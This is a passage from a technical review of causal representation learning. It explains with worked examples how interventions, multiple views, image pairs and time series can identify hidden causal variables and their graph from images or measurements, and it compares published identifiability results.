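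The method looks for a weighted sum of the measurements that, in every environment, is independent of what remains after subtracting its influence. Such a sum must be a variable without causes. The method removes that variable's influence, repeats the search to get a causal order, and then deletes the unnecessary arrows. This recovers the graph, but a variable can remain mixed with any parent that is also a direct cause of all of that variable's children. In the chain of blocks, the method recovers the brightness of the left and middle blocks unmixed, but its estimate for the right block may include some of the middle block's brightness.

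To demonstrate their method, Chen and colleagues generated news items, fairy tales and plain texts, and passed them through six language models. They expected three latent variables (the background, condition and ending of each story), with an arrow from each earlier part to each later one. Using the models' internal activity, their method found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, while an earlier method found eight. But they based the "correct" graph on common sense, and because it connects every pair of variables, the comparison favours methods that keep too many arrows.

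### Interventions with several targets

A drug or a gene edit may change several mechanisms at once. Squires and colleagues propose checking for this with their rank result, which implies that no difference can have a rank above 2 if each intervention has a single target. They tested the check on 500 simulated models with one target per intervention and 500 with two, using 2,500 samples, and it distinguished the two groups much better than chance.

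An intervention with more than one target can still pass the check. For example, perfect interventions on the left and middle blocks together change only the directions h₁ and h₂, so the difference has rank at most 2 and looks like the result of intervening on the middle block alone. Intervening on the middle and right blocks together generally gives rank 3, which would fail the check.

Intervening on several variables at once can also reduce the number of interventions needed. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) force several variables to constant values in each environment, without assuming the targets are known. Each forced variable removes one dimension of variation from the data. If every variable is constant in a different set of environments, and none of these sets contains another, comparing the remaining dimensions reveals both the targets and the mixing matrix.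 With four interventions, for instance, each of six variables can be constant in a different pair of them. Ten interventions are enough for 252 variables, which would require 252 single-target interventions in the worst case. For three blocks, the design does not reduce the number of interventions.

Learning the graph also requires two datasets in which no variable is forced, with each variable's noise variance changing by a different ratio from one dataset to the other. Lee and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the sample size their method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of latent variables and about quadruples when the weakest arrow's weight is halved.

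*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) recovers the hidden variables, up to order and scale, by searching for the unmixing in which the interventions affect as few coordinates as possible. The search is needed because an intervention makes some variables constant, but mixing hides this by leaving every measurement varying.

### Curved mixing, noise and the number of variables

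If pixel values level off as a block gets brighter, the photographs lie on a curved surface that spans more than three dimensions. The rank of the precision matrix then exceeds the number of latent variables, and the differences no longer isolate one equation. Some of the guarantees require only the mixing to be linear. According to a review by Chen and colleagues, Varici and colleagues kept the mixing linear but allowed nonlinear causal equations, and also found that one perfect intervention per variable is enough. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) instead assumes linear causal equations and allows a nonlinear mixing.

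Measurement noise can cause errors that do not show up in the rank. Suppose both measurements in the two-variable example have independent noise with variance 0.1, less than 1% of their variance in the data without interventions. After the intervention on z₂, the difference between the precision matrices still has rank 1, but its direction changes from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.84). The readout of z₂ becomes 1.16z₂ − 0.32z₁ plus noise, so it now partly depends on z₁.

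Noise also makes it harder to count the latent variables. Without noise, the covariance matrix of the block photographs has rank 3. If every pixel has its own noise, the rank is 2,500. In the version of their algorithm for real data, Squires and colleagues set the number of latent variables equal to the number of interventions, which is correct only if exactly one intervention targets each variable.

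### Simulations and lung cancer cells

Squires and colleagues tested the method on 500 random models with five latent variables and ten measurements, without measurement noise. Each pair of latent variables had an arrow with probability 0.75. The perfect interventions also raised the target's noise variance from a value between 2 and 4 to one between 6 and 8. As the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the median errors in the readouts and in the causal parameters fell, and the program identified every target in a larger share of the models.

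Ranks estimated from finite samples are never exact, so the program counts a matrix as rank 1 if its largest singular value accounts for at least 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Raising this threshold leaves more arrows in the graph.

For a more realistic test, they used data from 90,000 lung cancer cells carrying 83 different mutations of the gene KRAS. They fitted a model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, set its small weights to zero, and used the result as the true model in a simulation. The method recovered this model as the simulated sample grew from 1 million to 100 million. The samples had to be larger than before because the weights were smaller. The real dataset averages only about 1,000 cells per mutation, so the simulation is little evidence that the method would recover a graph from the real cells.

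Squires and colleagues also ran the method on all 83 mutations and 83 genes. This assumes that each mutation is a perfect intervention on a different latent variable, which is a strong assumption for 83 changes to the same gene. Several mutations at two positions known to drive cancer affected latent variables with many descendants. In data from 589 lung cancer patients, five of the latent variables were associated with survival. These associations are plausible, but they do not test the arrows in the learned graph, because a weighted sum of gene activities can predict survival without causing it. Squires and colleagues call the output exploratory.

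### Estimating the variables from noisy measurements

*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) includes measurement noise in the model but assumes much more about the rest. The user supplies the causal graph and the targets of every intervention, so the method estimates the latent variables and the mixing matrix but doesn't learn the graph. The columns of the mixing matrix must also be perpendicular. The blocks satisfy this if their pictures don't overlap, but groups of genes that share members might not.

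Empirical Bayes means learning the typical distribution of the true values from the data, and using it to correct each noisy measurement. For a measurement y with noise variance σ², the best estimate of the true value is

E[true value | y] = y + σ² · (d/dy) log f(y)

where f is the density of the noisy measurements. If the true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1, the formula gives 0.8y, so it shrinks each measurement towards the mean. Wu and colleagues estimate the slope of log f for each latent variable from its own noisy value, those of its parents, and whether the experimenter targeted it. The program alternates between correcting the latent variables and updating the mixing matrix and noise variance.

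In simulations with a chain of four latent variables and 100 measurements, supplying the true graph or a complete graph in the right causal order gave the best results. A second simulation used a real network of 11 proteins that regulate blood cell development, with simulated activity levels and 800 cells per condition. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared size of the true values, so always guessing zero would score 1.

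| Method | Mixing known | Mixing learned |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bayes, true graph | 0.042 | 0.796 |
| Empirical Bayes, no arrows | 0.045 | 0.792 |
| No shrinkage | 0.062 | 1.046 |

Supplying the true graph made little difference, but having to learn the mixing multiplied the error by almost 20. With the true graph supplied, the average correlation between true and estimated variables fell from 0.97 to 0.60. The right-hand column also overstates the benefit of shrinkage, because the empirical Bayes runs started from a better initial guess, based on how interventions shifted the averages.

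Wu and colleagues then used real measurements of 11 signalling proteins in immune cells as the latent variables, and simulated only the mixing and its noise. When the program had to learn the mixing, shrinkage roughly halved the median error in the proteins' values but did not improve the estimate of the mixing matrix. The median MCC was 0.37 with the accepted protein network and 0.41 with a graph with no arrows. This may be partly because the accepted network is an acyclic graph, which cannot represent the feedback loops among the real proteins.

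## Interventions when the map to pixels is nonlinear

The pixels of a photograph are usually a nonlinear function of the hidden variables. For example, if a ball is on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, averaging the pixels gives two faint balls. If the function were linear, it would give one ball in the middle. The linear method of Squires and colleagues therefore fails on such photographs.

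Comparing batches of photographs can still isolate the equation that changed. Let V(z) be the factor by which the camera stretches volume near the brightness values z, so that the density of the photographs is p(z)/V(z). The same camera took every batch, so V(z) cancels when we divide the density after an intervention by the density before it. The unchanged equations cancel too, which leaves

log p_after(x) − log p_before(x) = log q(zₜ | parents) − log p(zₜ | parents)

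where t is the target, and p and q on the right are its old and new conditional distributions. We can estimate the left-hand side without knowing any latent variable, by training a classifier to tell the two batches apart. If the batches are equally large, the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal this difference. Each intervention therefore gives every photograph a number that any correct code has to reproduce.

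In the two-block scene, the left block's brightness is z₁ = ε₁ and the right block's is z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂, with noise variances 1 and 0.36. If an intervention raises the left block's average brightness from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio between images with and without the intervention is z₁ − ½. The log-odds from an ideal classifier for these two batches therefore give the left block's brightness up to a constant. After an intervention on the right block, the ratio generally depends on both blocks, and separating them takes further assumptions or interventions.

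### Do-interventions and the range of values

A do-intervention gives no such number, because it restricts the photographs to a slice where one variable is constant. The useful evidence is then the range of values the variables can take. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses this evidence, assuming that each pixel is a polynomial in the latent variables.

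The polynomial assumption determines the latent variables up to an unknown linear map and a shift, even without interventions. Suppose there is one latent variable z, the pixels are polynomials in z of degree two, and the learned decoder has the same form. Perfect reconstruction then makes both the code ẑ and its square ẑ² polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be a linear function of z plus a constant. The same reasoning applies with several variables.

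Do-interventions remove the linear mixing. For example, a do-intervention might set the middle of three blocks to brightness 3 in every image of a batch. The program then searches for a weighted sum of the code's coordinates that stays constant across the batch. The left and right blocks still vary freely, so a sum that included either would vary too. The constant sum must therefore be the middle block's brightness, up to shift and scale. The program can do this without being given the target or the forced value, and one do-intervention per variable is enough to recover all the variables.

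This argument makes no assumption about the causal graph, which may even contain cycles. It works equally well if, instead of intervening, someone selects the photographs in which a variable had a certain value. It recovers the variables but not the arrows between them, which have to be found in a separate step.

In simulations with six or ten latent variables, Ahuja and colleagues obtained a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between 0.60 and 0.80 with reconstruction alone, and at least 0.95 after adding one do-intervention per variable. For the largest polynomials, which had 286 terms, they used only 200 measurements, fewer than the theorem requires, and the method still reached an MCC of at least 0.97.

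Ranges can also help when the intervention leaves some randomness. Suppose one ball normally confines another to part of a box, and an intervention lets the second ball go anywhere in the box, wherever the first one is. The joint range of the two positions is then a rectangle, even if the positions remain correlated. A linear mixture generally turns the rectangle into a slanted parallelogram, so requiring rectangular ranges narrows down the mixture. If every pair of variables already has a rectangular range, no intervention is necessary. This only works for variables with sharp limits, which Gaussian brightness values don't have.

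Without the polynomial assumption, one do-intervention per variable is not enough to identify the variables. Suppose the left block is forced to 2 in one batch and the right block is forced to 2 in another. Neither batch contains brightness pairs from a small disc around (0, 0). If we rearrange the values inside that disc without changing their density, the new code has the same distribution as the true one in every batch, and a decoder that first reverses the rearrangement produces the same photographs.

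Forcing each variable to more values leaves smaller gaps between those values in which the variables can still be mixed. On rendered images of two balls whose coordinates followed a linear SCM, Ahuja and colleagues got an MCC of 0.43 with one forced value per coordinate and 0.84 with five. Using nine brought almost no further gain.

### Soft interventions with polynomial mixing

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, keep the polynomial mixing but allow the target to go on depending on its causes. They too start from the result that only a linear map and a shift remain unknown. One of their examples shows how much damage a linear map can do. Let

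z₁ = ε₁
z₂ = z₁ + ε₂

with both noise variances equal to 1. One intervention adds 1 to z₁, and another adds 1 to the equation for z₂. If these variables were measured directly, the first intervention would reveal the arrow, because it also shifts z₂.

We can replace z₁ with v = z₂ − z₁, which is just ε₂. Since z₂ = v + ε₁, the pair (v, z₂) looks like an SCM in which v causes z₂ and ε₁ is the noise. The intervention on z₁ then looks like one on z₂, and the intervention on z₂ looks like one on v. Both models fit all three datasets, but the target of the first intervention causes the target of the second in the true model, and the arrow is reversed in the false one.

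The false model works because subtracting z₁ from z₂ hides the effect of the first intervention. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming linear interventional faithfulness. Roughly, this means that adding a linear combination of variables the intervention's target does not influence cannot cancel the intervention's effect on the target or on certain of its children. A linear SCM with any arrows violates this assumption, because subtracting a variable's weighted parents leaves only its noise.

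Nonlinear equations can satisfy this assumption. For example, if z₂ = z₁² + ε₂ and the intervention raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4, the average of z₂ + cz₁ rises from 1 to 4 for every c. Under this assumption, one soft intervention per variable is enough to determine the transitive closure of the graph, and each variable up to a linear mixture with its ancestors. The targets may be unknown, and several interventions may have the same target.

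### Linear equations behind any camera

Another way to limit the possibilities is to restrict the SCM instead of the map to pixels. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues assume linear equations with Gaussian noise and let the map be any smooth, invertible function.

If the latent variables z are Gaussian, the log-odds that a sample came from an interventional batch rather than the observational one are a quadratic function of z. Apart from terms due to shifts in the mean, they equal −½zᵀ(Θₜ − Θ₀)z plus a constant, where Θ₀ and Θₜ are the precision matrices of z before and after the intervention. As in the linear theory, Θₜ − Θ₀ has rank 1 if the intervened variable has no causes and at most rank 2 otherwise.

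The rank is now visible in the geometry of the photographs. If the target has no causes, all photographs with the same value of the target have the same log-odds. The proof starts from such variables and works down the causal order until only a linear map remains unknown, then applies Squires and colleagues' argument. One perfect intervention per variable determines the graph, the targets and the weights, up to the order and scale of the variables. With soft interventions that change more than the noise, the data determine the transitive closure of the graph.

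The theorem fails for do-interventions, as the stirred disc illustrates. With stochastic interventions, stirring would generally change the log-odds of individual photographs, so the false code would no longer fit. The theorem also fails if the noise is allowed to have any distribution.

The proof suggests a method of estimation, which is called contrastive because it learns by comparing datasets. Buchholz and colleagues train a classifier for each intervention, all sharing one encoder h. Its output for a photograph x has the same form as the true log-odds:

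αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ(x)² + γᵢhᵢ(x) + (wᵢ · h(x))²

The terms with βᵢ and γᵢ describe the target's new distribution, and the last term describes its old equation. For the right block under a perfect intervention that gives it mean 0 and variance 1, the correct settings are β = ½, γ = 0 and w = (−0.94, 1.18). The ratio 0.94/1.18 is the arrow's weight, 0.8. The training objective also penalizes cycles and the total strength of the arrows. The method has no decoder, so it never reconstructs an image.

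Buchholz and colleagues tested it on random models with ten latent variables, 100 measurements and a strongly nonlinear mixing. The learned graphs had an average structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 1.6, compared with 18.6 for an empty graph. The MCC was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for a standard VAE. The program was given the number of latent variables and the expected number of arrows. Their tests with five variables are weaker evidence about learning the graph, because the settings connected every pair of variables and left only the direction of the arrows to learn.

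Training often failed to find the best solution when the interventions did not shift the target's mean, even though the identifiability theorem covers that case.

### A score difference worked out

The score function is the gradient of the log density. It has one derivative for each variable, which measures how the log density changes as that variable increases. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these derivatives change between batches.

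For the untouched two-block scene, the log density is −z₁²/2 − (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.72 plus a constant. Consider three interventions:

- **A** raises the mean of the left block from 0 to 1.
- **B** cuts the right block off from the left one and gives it mean 0 and variance 1.
- **C** also cuts it off, but gives it mean 1 and variance 1.

Intervention B replaces the second term of the log density by −z₂²/2, so the log density changes by

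−z₂²/2 + (z₂ − 0.8z₁)²/0.72 + constant

Differentiating with respect to z₁ and z₂ gives the middle row of this table:

| Batches compared | Change in the z₁ derivative | Change in the z₂ derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A minus untouched | 1 | 0 |
| B minus untouched | 1.78z₁ − 2.22z₂ | 1.78z₂ − 2.22z₁ |
| C minus B | 0 | 1 |

In a photograph with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1.1, the changes in the middle row are −0.67 and −0.27. The left block's derivative changes even though the intervention was on the right block, because the old equation for z₂ contained z₁. In general, a perfect intervention changes only the derivatives for the target and its parents, so once we know the variables, we can read the arrows from which derivatives change. Between two perfect interventions on the same variable, only the target's derivative differs, as in the last row.

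This pattern does not hold for a wrong code, such as (z₁, u) with u = z₂ − 0.8z₁. The log density difference between C and B is z₂ − ½, which in the new coordinates is u + 0.8z₁ − ½. Its derivatives with respect to z₁ and u are 0.8 and 1, so two entries are nonzero where the true code has one. The algorithm searches for the encoder and decoder that reconstruct the photographs and leave the fewest nonzero entries.

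It doesn't have to estimate new score functions for each candidate, because

score difference in the code = Jᵀ × score difference in the pixels

where J is the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. The program estimates the pixel differences once and multiplies them by the Jacobian of each candidate decoder. A classifier provides one estimate, since the gradient of its log-odds is exactly this difference. The contrastive and score-based methods therefore draw on the same information, but Varici and colleagues don't need a formula for the SCM.

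When the mixing is linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough. With soft interventions, their method recovers the graph's transitive closure, or the full graph if the equations are sufficiently nonlinear.

### Any equations behind any camera

Comparing C with B is also the main idea behind a theorem that assumes no parametric form. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes two different perfect interventions on each variable. The density ratio of the two batches depends only on their shared target, and a learned code must produce the same ratio from a single coordinate. If the ratio always rises or always falls with the target, that coordinate must be a function of one true variable. The graph then follows from the independences between the recovered variables, provided no influences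 cancel exactly.

The two interventions on each variable must give it densities that differ everywhere. In a region where the two densities are equal, their ratio contains no information about the variable. If this happens for two variables at once, they can again be mixed within that region without changing the observed distributions.

The theorem requires the experimenter to know which two batches share a target, but not what the targets are. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on single variables, knowing this is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from the names of the variables. Hidden variables have no names to begin with, so the theorem's assumption is stronger than the phrase "unknown targets" suggests.

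Varici and colleagues remove the requirement to know which batches share a target. If two batches have different targets, the coordinates of both targets change between them, so a wrong pairing generally produces extra nonzero entries. Their result also requires a batch of photographs taken without any intervention, which the theorem with known pairs does not.

For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that one batch of data without interventions and one perfect intervention per variable are enough to identify the variables and their graph. The hard part of the proof is ruling out codes that attribute each intervention to the wrong variable. Such codes can fit the data only if the distributions before and after the intervention match in a special way, and the theorem assumes that they don't.

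Even unlimited interventions of this kind identify each variable only up to a nonlinear change of scale. We therefore cannot say by how many units the right block brightens when the left one does, but we can measure the strength of the influence in terms of information. One measure is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the distribution that results from cutting the arrow and feeding the right block an independent copy of the left block's brightness. For the two blocks, this divergence is 0.51, whatever scale the code uses.

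### The graph without the variables

The graph can be easier to recover than the variables. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) makes no assumption about the form of the equations and allows noisy pixels. It uses only which pairs of observed variables are dependent in each batch.

In the three-block scene, pixels on all three blocks are dependent when nobody touches the blocks. After a perfect intervention on the middle block, pixels on the left block are independent of those on the other two, while pixels on the middle and right blocks remain dependent on each other. Each hidden variable creates a group of mutually dependent pixels, and how these groups split across batches shows which pixels belong to which variable and how the variables are linked. One perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough, and the method doesn't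 require the number of hidden variables as an input.

The direction of some arrows, which Jiang and Aragam call isolated edges, remains undetermined. With only two blocks of pixels, the blocks become independent of each other after one intervention and stay dependent after the other. Either direction of the arrow would produce this pattern, so the direction can't be determined if nobody recorded the target of each intervention.

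The method also requires that when two hidden variables are independent, some pixel belonging to one is independent of some pixel belonging to the other. Automatic exposure would violate this, because it makes every pixel depend on every block. We also learn only that something visible in one part of the picture influences something visible in another, and can't read the value of either from a photograph.

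### Environments that change several things at once

Ng and colleagues drop most of the restrictions on interventions, which may be soft, may have several unknown targets, and need not come in pairs. Their theorem instead assumes that there are many environments and that each variable follows an equation of the form zᵢ = fᵢ(parents) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian and the functions are not all linear.

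The proof uses higher derivatives of the log density. If two variables are independent given all the others, the derivative with respect to both is zero, which shows which variables have a direct statistical link but not which way the arrow points. The direction comes from third derivatives. Suppose z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = z₁² + ε₂, with both noise variances equal to 1. The second derivatives of the log density are

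with respect to z₂: −1
with respect to z₁: −1 + 2z₂ − 6z₁²

Only the first of these second derivatives is constant, so its own derivatives are zero. The second derivative is always constant for a variable without children and usually varies for a variable with children. The algorithm finds a childless variable, takes its statistical neighbours as its parents, and repeats the search on the remaining variables. In a linear SCM both second derivatives would be constant, so the argument fails for the linear SCMs that the contrastive method assumes.

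Because the coordinates are unknown, the derivatives contain additional unknown terms. Comparing environments eliminates these terms, but each term requires another environment. For a chain of three variables, the theorem requires at least 14 environments.

It then recovers the full graph. As in the linear method of Chen and colleagues, each variable may remain mixed with its surrounding parents, the parents that also directly cause all its children. A simulation with three latent variables showed this pattern. In a revised version of the paper, Ng and colleagues withdrew a claim to have improved on Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), who reached the same degree of recovery with paired soft interventions on single variables.

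Linear equations can work with general environments under a different assumption. Ni describes a 2026 result for linear Gaussian models whose weights and noise distributions vary with an observed context. In these models, the variables can be recovered up to order and scale through a nonlinear mixing if the contexts vary enough and the causal influences vanish in one reference condition. The reference condition acts much like a perfect intervention on every variable at once, because it makes the true variables independent, while the components of a code that blends two of them generally remain dependent.

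### The results side by side

In the table, "any smooth" mixing still has to be invertible on the images it produces.

| Result | SCM | Mixing | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any, even with cycles | Polynomial | One do-intervention per variable | Variables, up to order, shift and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any with bounded variables | Polynomial | Soft, if the target's range no longer depends on the other variables | Variables, up to linear mixing within groups |
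| Zhang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Polynomial | One soft intervention per variable | Transitive closure; variables up to linear mixing with ancestors |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Any smooth | One perfect intervention per variable | Graph and variables, up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Any smooth | One soft intervention per variable, changing more than the noise | Transitive closure; variables up to a linear map |
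| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any with two variables | Any smooth | Untouched batch and one perfect intervention per variable | Graph and variables, up to order and a nonlinear change of each variable |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any smooth | Two perfect interventions per variable, known pairs | Same as above |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Any smooth | Untouched batch and two perfect interventions per variable, unknown pairs | Same as above |
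| Jiang and Aragam | Any | Any, with noise, if not every pixel depends on every variable | Untouched batch and one perfect intervention per variable | Graph, except for the direction of isolated edges |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Any smooth | Many environments, soft, several targets | Graph; each variable up to mixing with surrounding parents |
| 2026 result described by Ni | Linear, Gaussian, varying with context | Nonlinear | Varied contexts, one without causal influences | Variables, up to order and scale |

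Moran and Aragam point out that identifiability is harder to achieve without constraints on the form of the functions. Estimation is also difficult, because the classifier, which is also used to measure the light, must be accurate for every photograph, including those that are rare in both batches.

### Who can arrange a single-variable intervention?

Most of these theorems assume that every batch changes exactly one hidden variable and that every variable is changed in at least one batch. It is hard to see how an experimenter could arrange this without already knowing the variables. Someone who turns up a lamp brightens all three blocks, and cannot tell from the pixels that this was three interventions instead of one. Allowing unknown targets only partly answers the objection, because "exactly one target" is still an assumption about the hidden variables.

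The equipment sometimes supports that claim, as in Varici and colleagues' example of a robot arm filmed by a camera, where the hidden variables are the joint angles and an intervention sets one joint. Even here the intervention may be soft, since the angles a joint can reach may depend on the other joints. And an engineer who can move one joint at a time already knows what the variables are, so discovering them from images is less valuable.

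A better response is to allow each intervention to have several targets. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) does this for linear mixing, using the fact that score differences add across targets. Suppose three batches change the left and middle blocks, the middle and right blocks, and the left and right blocks, and that each block changes the same way whenever it is targeted. If L, M and R are the score differences that single interventions would have produced, the batches give L + M, M + R and L + R. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives 2L, which isolates the left block even though no batch changed that block alone.

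The program isn't given the targets, so it has to search for the right combination of score differences. If a combination isolates a variable with no causes, the result points in the same direction for every photograph, so the program can detect it. The search only works if the interventions cover enough different sets of targets. For example, if the left and middle blocks always change together, no combination of score differences can separate them.

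Lee and colleagues also answer the objection with a design that forces several variables in each environment, and they show that the targets don't need careful planning. But that result, like the score arithmetic, assumes linear mixing.

For nonlinear mixing, the theorem of Ng and colleagues is the most direct answer, because it allows the lamp to affect all three blocks. It requires the environments to differ in enough independent ways, instead of requiring control over which blocks the lamp affects. Suppose the lamp adds the same amount to every block's equation, and the scene is photographed at 14 different lamp settings. At any given brightness values, the derivatives of the log density then change in proportion to the setting, so the 14 environments provide only one independent change, while the theorem needs 13.

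## Learning from image pairs, several views, time and labels

When every photograph shows a different moment, a program can only compare whole batches. Related photographs contain more information. They may show the same blocks before and after a change, show the same moment from several cameras, or be successive frames of a video. Labels can also help, even if they don't describe brightness.

### Before and after an unknown intervention

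Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, study pairs of images showing a system before and after a random perfect intervention on one variable, or none. Nobody records the target, and all the other variables keep the noise they had in the first image.

In the two-block scene, z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + ε₂. The table shows one photograph and two possible partners. The last column gives each image's noise encoding, the noise values that would have produced it under the original equations.

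| Image | Brightness (left, right) | Noise encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1.1) | (1, 0.3) |
| After setting the left block to 2 | (2, 1.9) | (2, 0.3) |
| After setting the right block to 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.3) |

The 1.9 is the counterfactual value calculated earlier for this photograph, so image pairs make a claim about a single moment observable.

Unlabelled pairs reveal their targets because an intervention changes only its target's noise encoding. Every intervention on the left block satisfies z̃₂ − z₂ = 0.8(z̃₁ − z₁), where the tilde marks the second image, and every intervention on the right block satisfies z̃₁ = z₁. These equations describe two surfaces in the space of pairs that meet only where nothing changed. A model that fits the data has to reproduce both surfaces, so it sorts the pairs by target.

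But the noise terms would also pass this test, since exactly one of them changes in each pair. Perfect interventions rule them out as the causal variables, because the target's new value must not depend on the first image. The right block's new brightness meets this condition, but its new noise encoding does not, because it equals z̃₂ − 0.8z₁ and so is lower when the left block was brighter.

Brehmer and colleagues prove that for real-valued variables, this independence forces each learned coordinate to be a function of one true variable. The graph then follows from which variables respond to which interventions. One perfect intervention per variable is enough if the equations and the map from variables to data are smooth. The general theorems for separate batches need two per variable.

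The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Soft interventions break it.** Replacing z₂ by z₁ + z₂ then fits all the pairs, just as it did in the linear theory.
- **So do variables that live on a circle.** Suppose the variables are two hues on a colour wheel, the first influences the second, and an intervention gives the second a uniformly random hue. The difference between the hues is then also uniform and independent of the first image. A model with no arrow, in which this difference is the second variable, can therefore fit the data equally well.
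- **Discrete variables cause trouble.** When Brehmer and colleagues used lights that were simply on or off, their method had difficulty separating them.
- **The noise has to stay fixed.** Two frames of a real video rarely differ by exactly one intervention, and Brehmer and colleagues leave open whether their setting is a useful approximation.

### Why an explicit graph was hard to train

The obvious way to use this theorem is to train a VAE whose prior is an SCM with a learnable graph. Brehmer and colleagues did this and found that training could get stuck on a wrong graph. In the two-block example, this might happen when the code contains the noise terms. The graph without arrows then fits the untouched images perfectly, and adding the true arrow makes the fit worse unless the code changes at the same time.

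The second version, the implicit latent causal model, has no graph during training. Its latent variables are the noise encodings e, and for each causal variable it learns a function that turns noise into the variable's value. For the right block, the correct function is 0.8e₁ + e₂.

The model assumes that after an intervention on the right block, this function returns a value independent of the old noise. Suppose the network currently uses a coefficient a where it should use 0.8. Since the new noise encoding is z̃₂ − 0.8e₁, the function returns

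a·e₁ + (z̃₂ − 0.8e₁) = z̃₂ + (a − 0.8)e₁

which is independent of e₁ only if a = 0.8. Moving a gradually from 0 towards 0.8 improves the fit all the way, so training never has to switch an arrow on or off.

The program infers the target from which noise coordinate changed most between the two images. It then forces the other coordinates to be equal in both images, so a wrong target makes the reconstruction worse. Training the encoder first with a simplified prior, then adding the functions, made success much more likely. After training, the user can run an ordinary causal discovery method on the recovered variables and inferred targets. Blanking out each noise term and checking which functions change takes less computation.

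Brehmer and colleagues compared the implicit model with a version that assumes independent factors:

| Data | DCI-D, implicit | DCI-D, independent factors | SHD, implicit | SHD, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, nonlinear mixing | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| Rendered objects under a spotlight, six graphs | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Robot arm pressing connected lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 | 5 |

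The simpler model identified the targets equally well, with an accuracy of at least 96% on all three datasets. But its graphs for the rendered objects scored the same as an empty graph would, given that the six true graphs have 1.67 arrows on average. We would expect this from a code made of noise terms. On these images, the model's DCI-D was 1.00 when the true graph had no arrows and 0.60 when an arrow connected every pair of variables.

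In simulations with linear equations, the implicit model worked reliably with up to about ten variables. Beyond that, it recovered both the variables and the graphs less accurately.

### Several views of the same moment

Researchers can find the variables without interventions if several instruments record the same moment and each measures only part of the system. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who has an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test. Each test depends on some aspects of the patient's health, and some aspects affect more than one test.

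For the three-block scene, suppose camera A sees the left and middle blocks and camera B sees the middle and right ones. Each camera k has an encoder gₖ, and training minimises

Σ E‖gₖ(xₖ) − gₗ(xₗ)‖ − Σ H(gₖ(xₖ))

where the first sum runs over pairs of cameras and H is the entropy. The first term makes the encoders agree on every pair of simultaneous photographs. Camera A's encoder cannot use the left block, because camera B doesn't see it and its brightness varies even when the middle block's is fixed. Both encoders could still agree by always returning the same constant. The entropy term prevents this by rewarding outputs that spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only solution left is an invertible function of the middle block's brightness.

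A third camera, C, sees the left and right blocks. It shares only the left block with camera A and only the right block with camera B. We can therefore recover all three brightness values, each up to a nonlinear change of scale. This requires no labels or interventions on the blocks, even though the values are correlated.

This recovers each hidden variable on an unknown scale, as the light meters did, and such measurements were not enough to determine the arrows in the Gaussian chain. To get the graph, Yao and colleagues suggest assuming that the equations are nonlinear with additive noise and then running a causal discovery method that tolerates unknown scales.

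Other combinations of views recover less. In the paper's main example, six latent variables generate four views. All the views contain variables 1 and 2, and each lacks a different one of the other four. Comparing three views can isolate the group {1, 2, 3}, but no comparison separates variable 1 from variable 2. Variable 3 can be separated from that pair if it is independent of them, which is a strong condition when the variables may cause one another.

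Training a new set of encoders for every combination of views would take a lot of computation, so the method uses one encoder per view and learns which coordinates to compare for each combination. In simulations with independent variables, the learned code predicted the shared variables almost perfectly (R² near 1) and the other variables not at all.

The method did worse on images, with DCI-D scores of 0.42 and 0.30 on two datasets where the second view differed from the first in a random subset of factors. Ada-GVAE, an autoencoder designed for such pairs, scored 0.11 and 0.09. Both methods have identifiability guarantees, so they fall short of a perfect score mostly because of training, finite data or violated assumptions. Yao and colleagues suspect that Ada-GVAE did worse because it has to reconstruct complicated images.

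The instruments don't always have to record at the same time. Komanduri and colleagues describe a related result for unpaired observations in which the set of visible variables changes from one observation to the next. It recovers the variables up to reordering, but only when the mixing is linear.

### Video and recorded actions

Time order removes one of the main obstacles to recovering causal variables. With still photographs, a code can store the noise terms instead of the causal variables, and the decoder can compute the causal effects between variables. In a video where causes act from one frame to the next, the noise in a variable such as brightness is the difference between its current value and the value predicted from the previous frame. A single frame doesn't determine that difference, so a code computed from one frame cannot store it.

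Penalising arrows, which was useless for still photographs, can now help. Suppose two blocks don't influence each other, and their brightness changes from frame to frame according to

z₁(t) = 0.9z₁(t−1) + noise
z₂(t) = 0.5z₂(t−1) + noise

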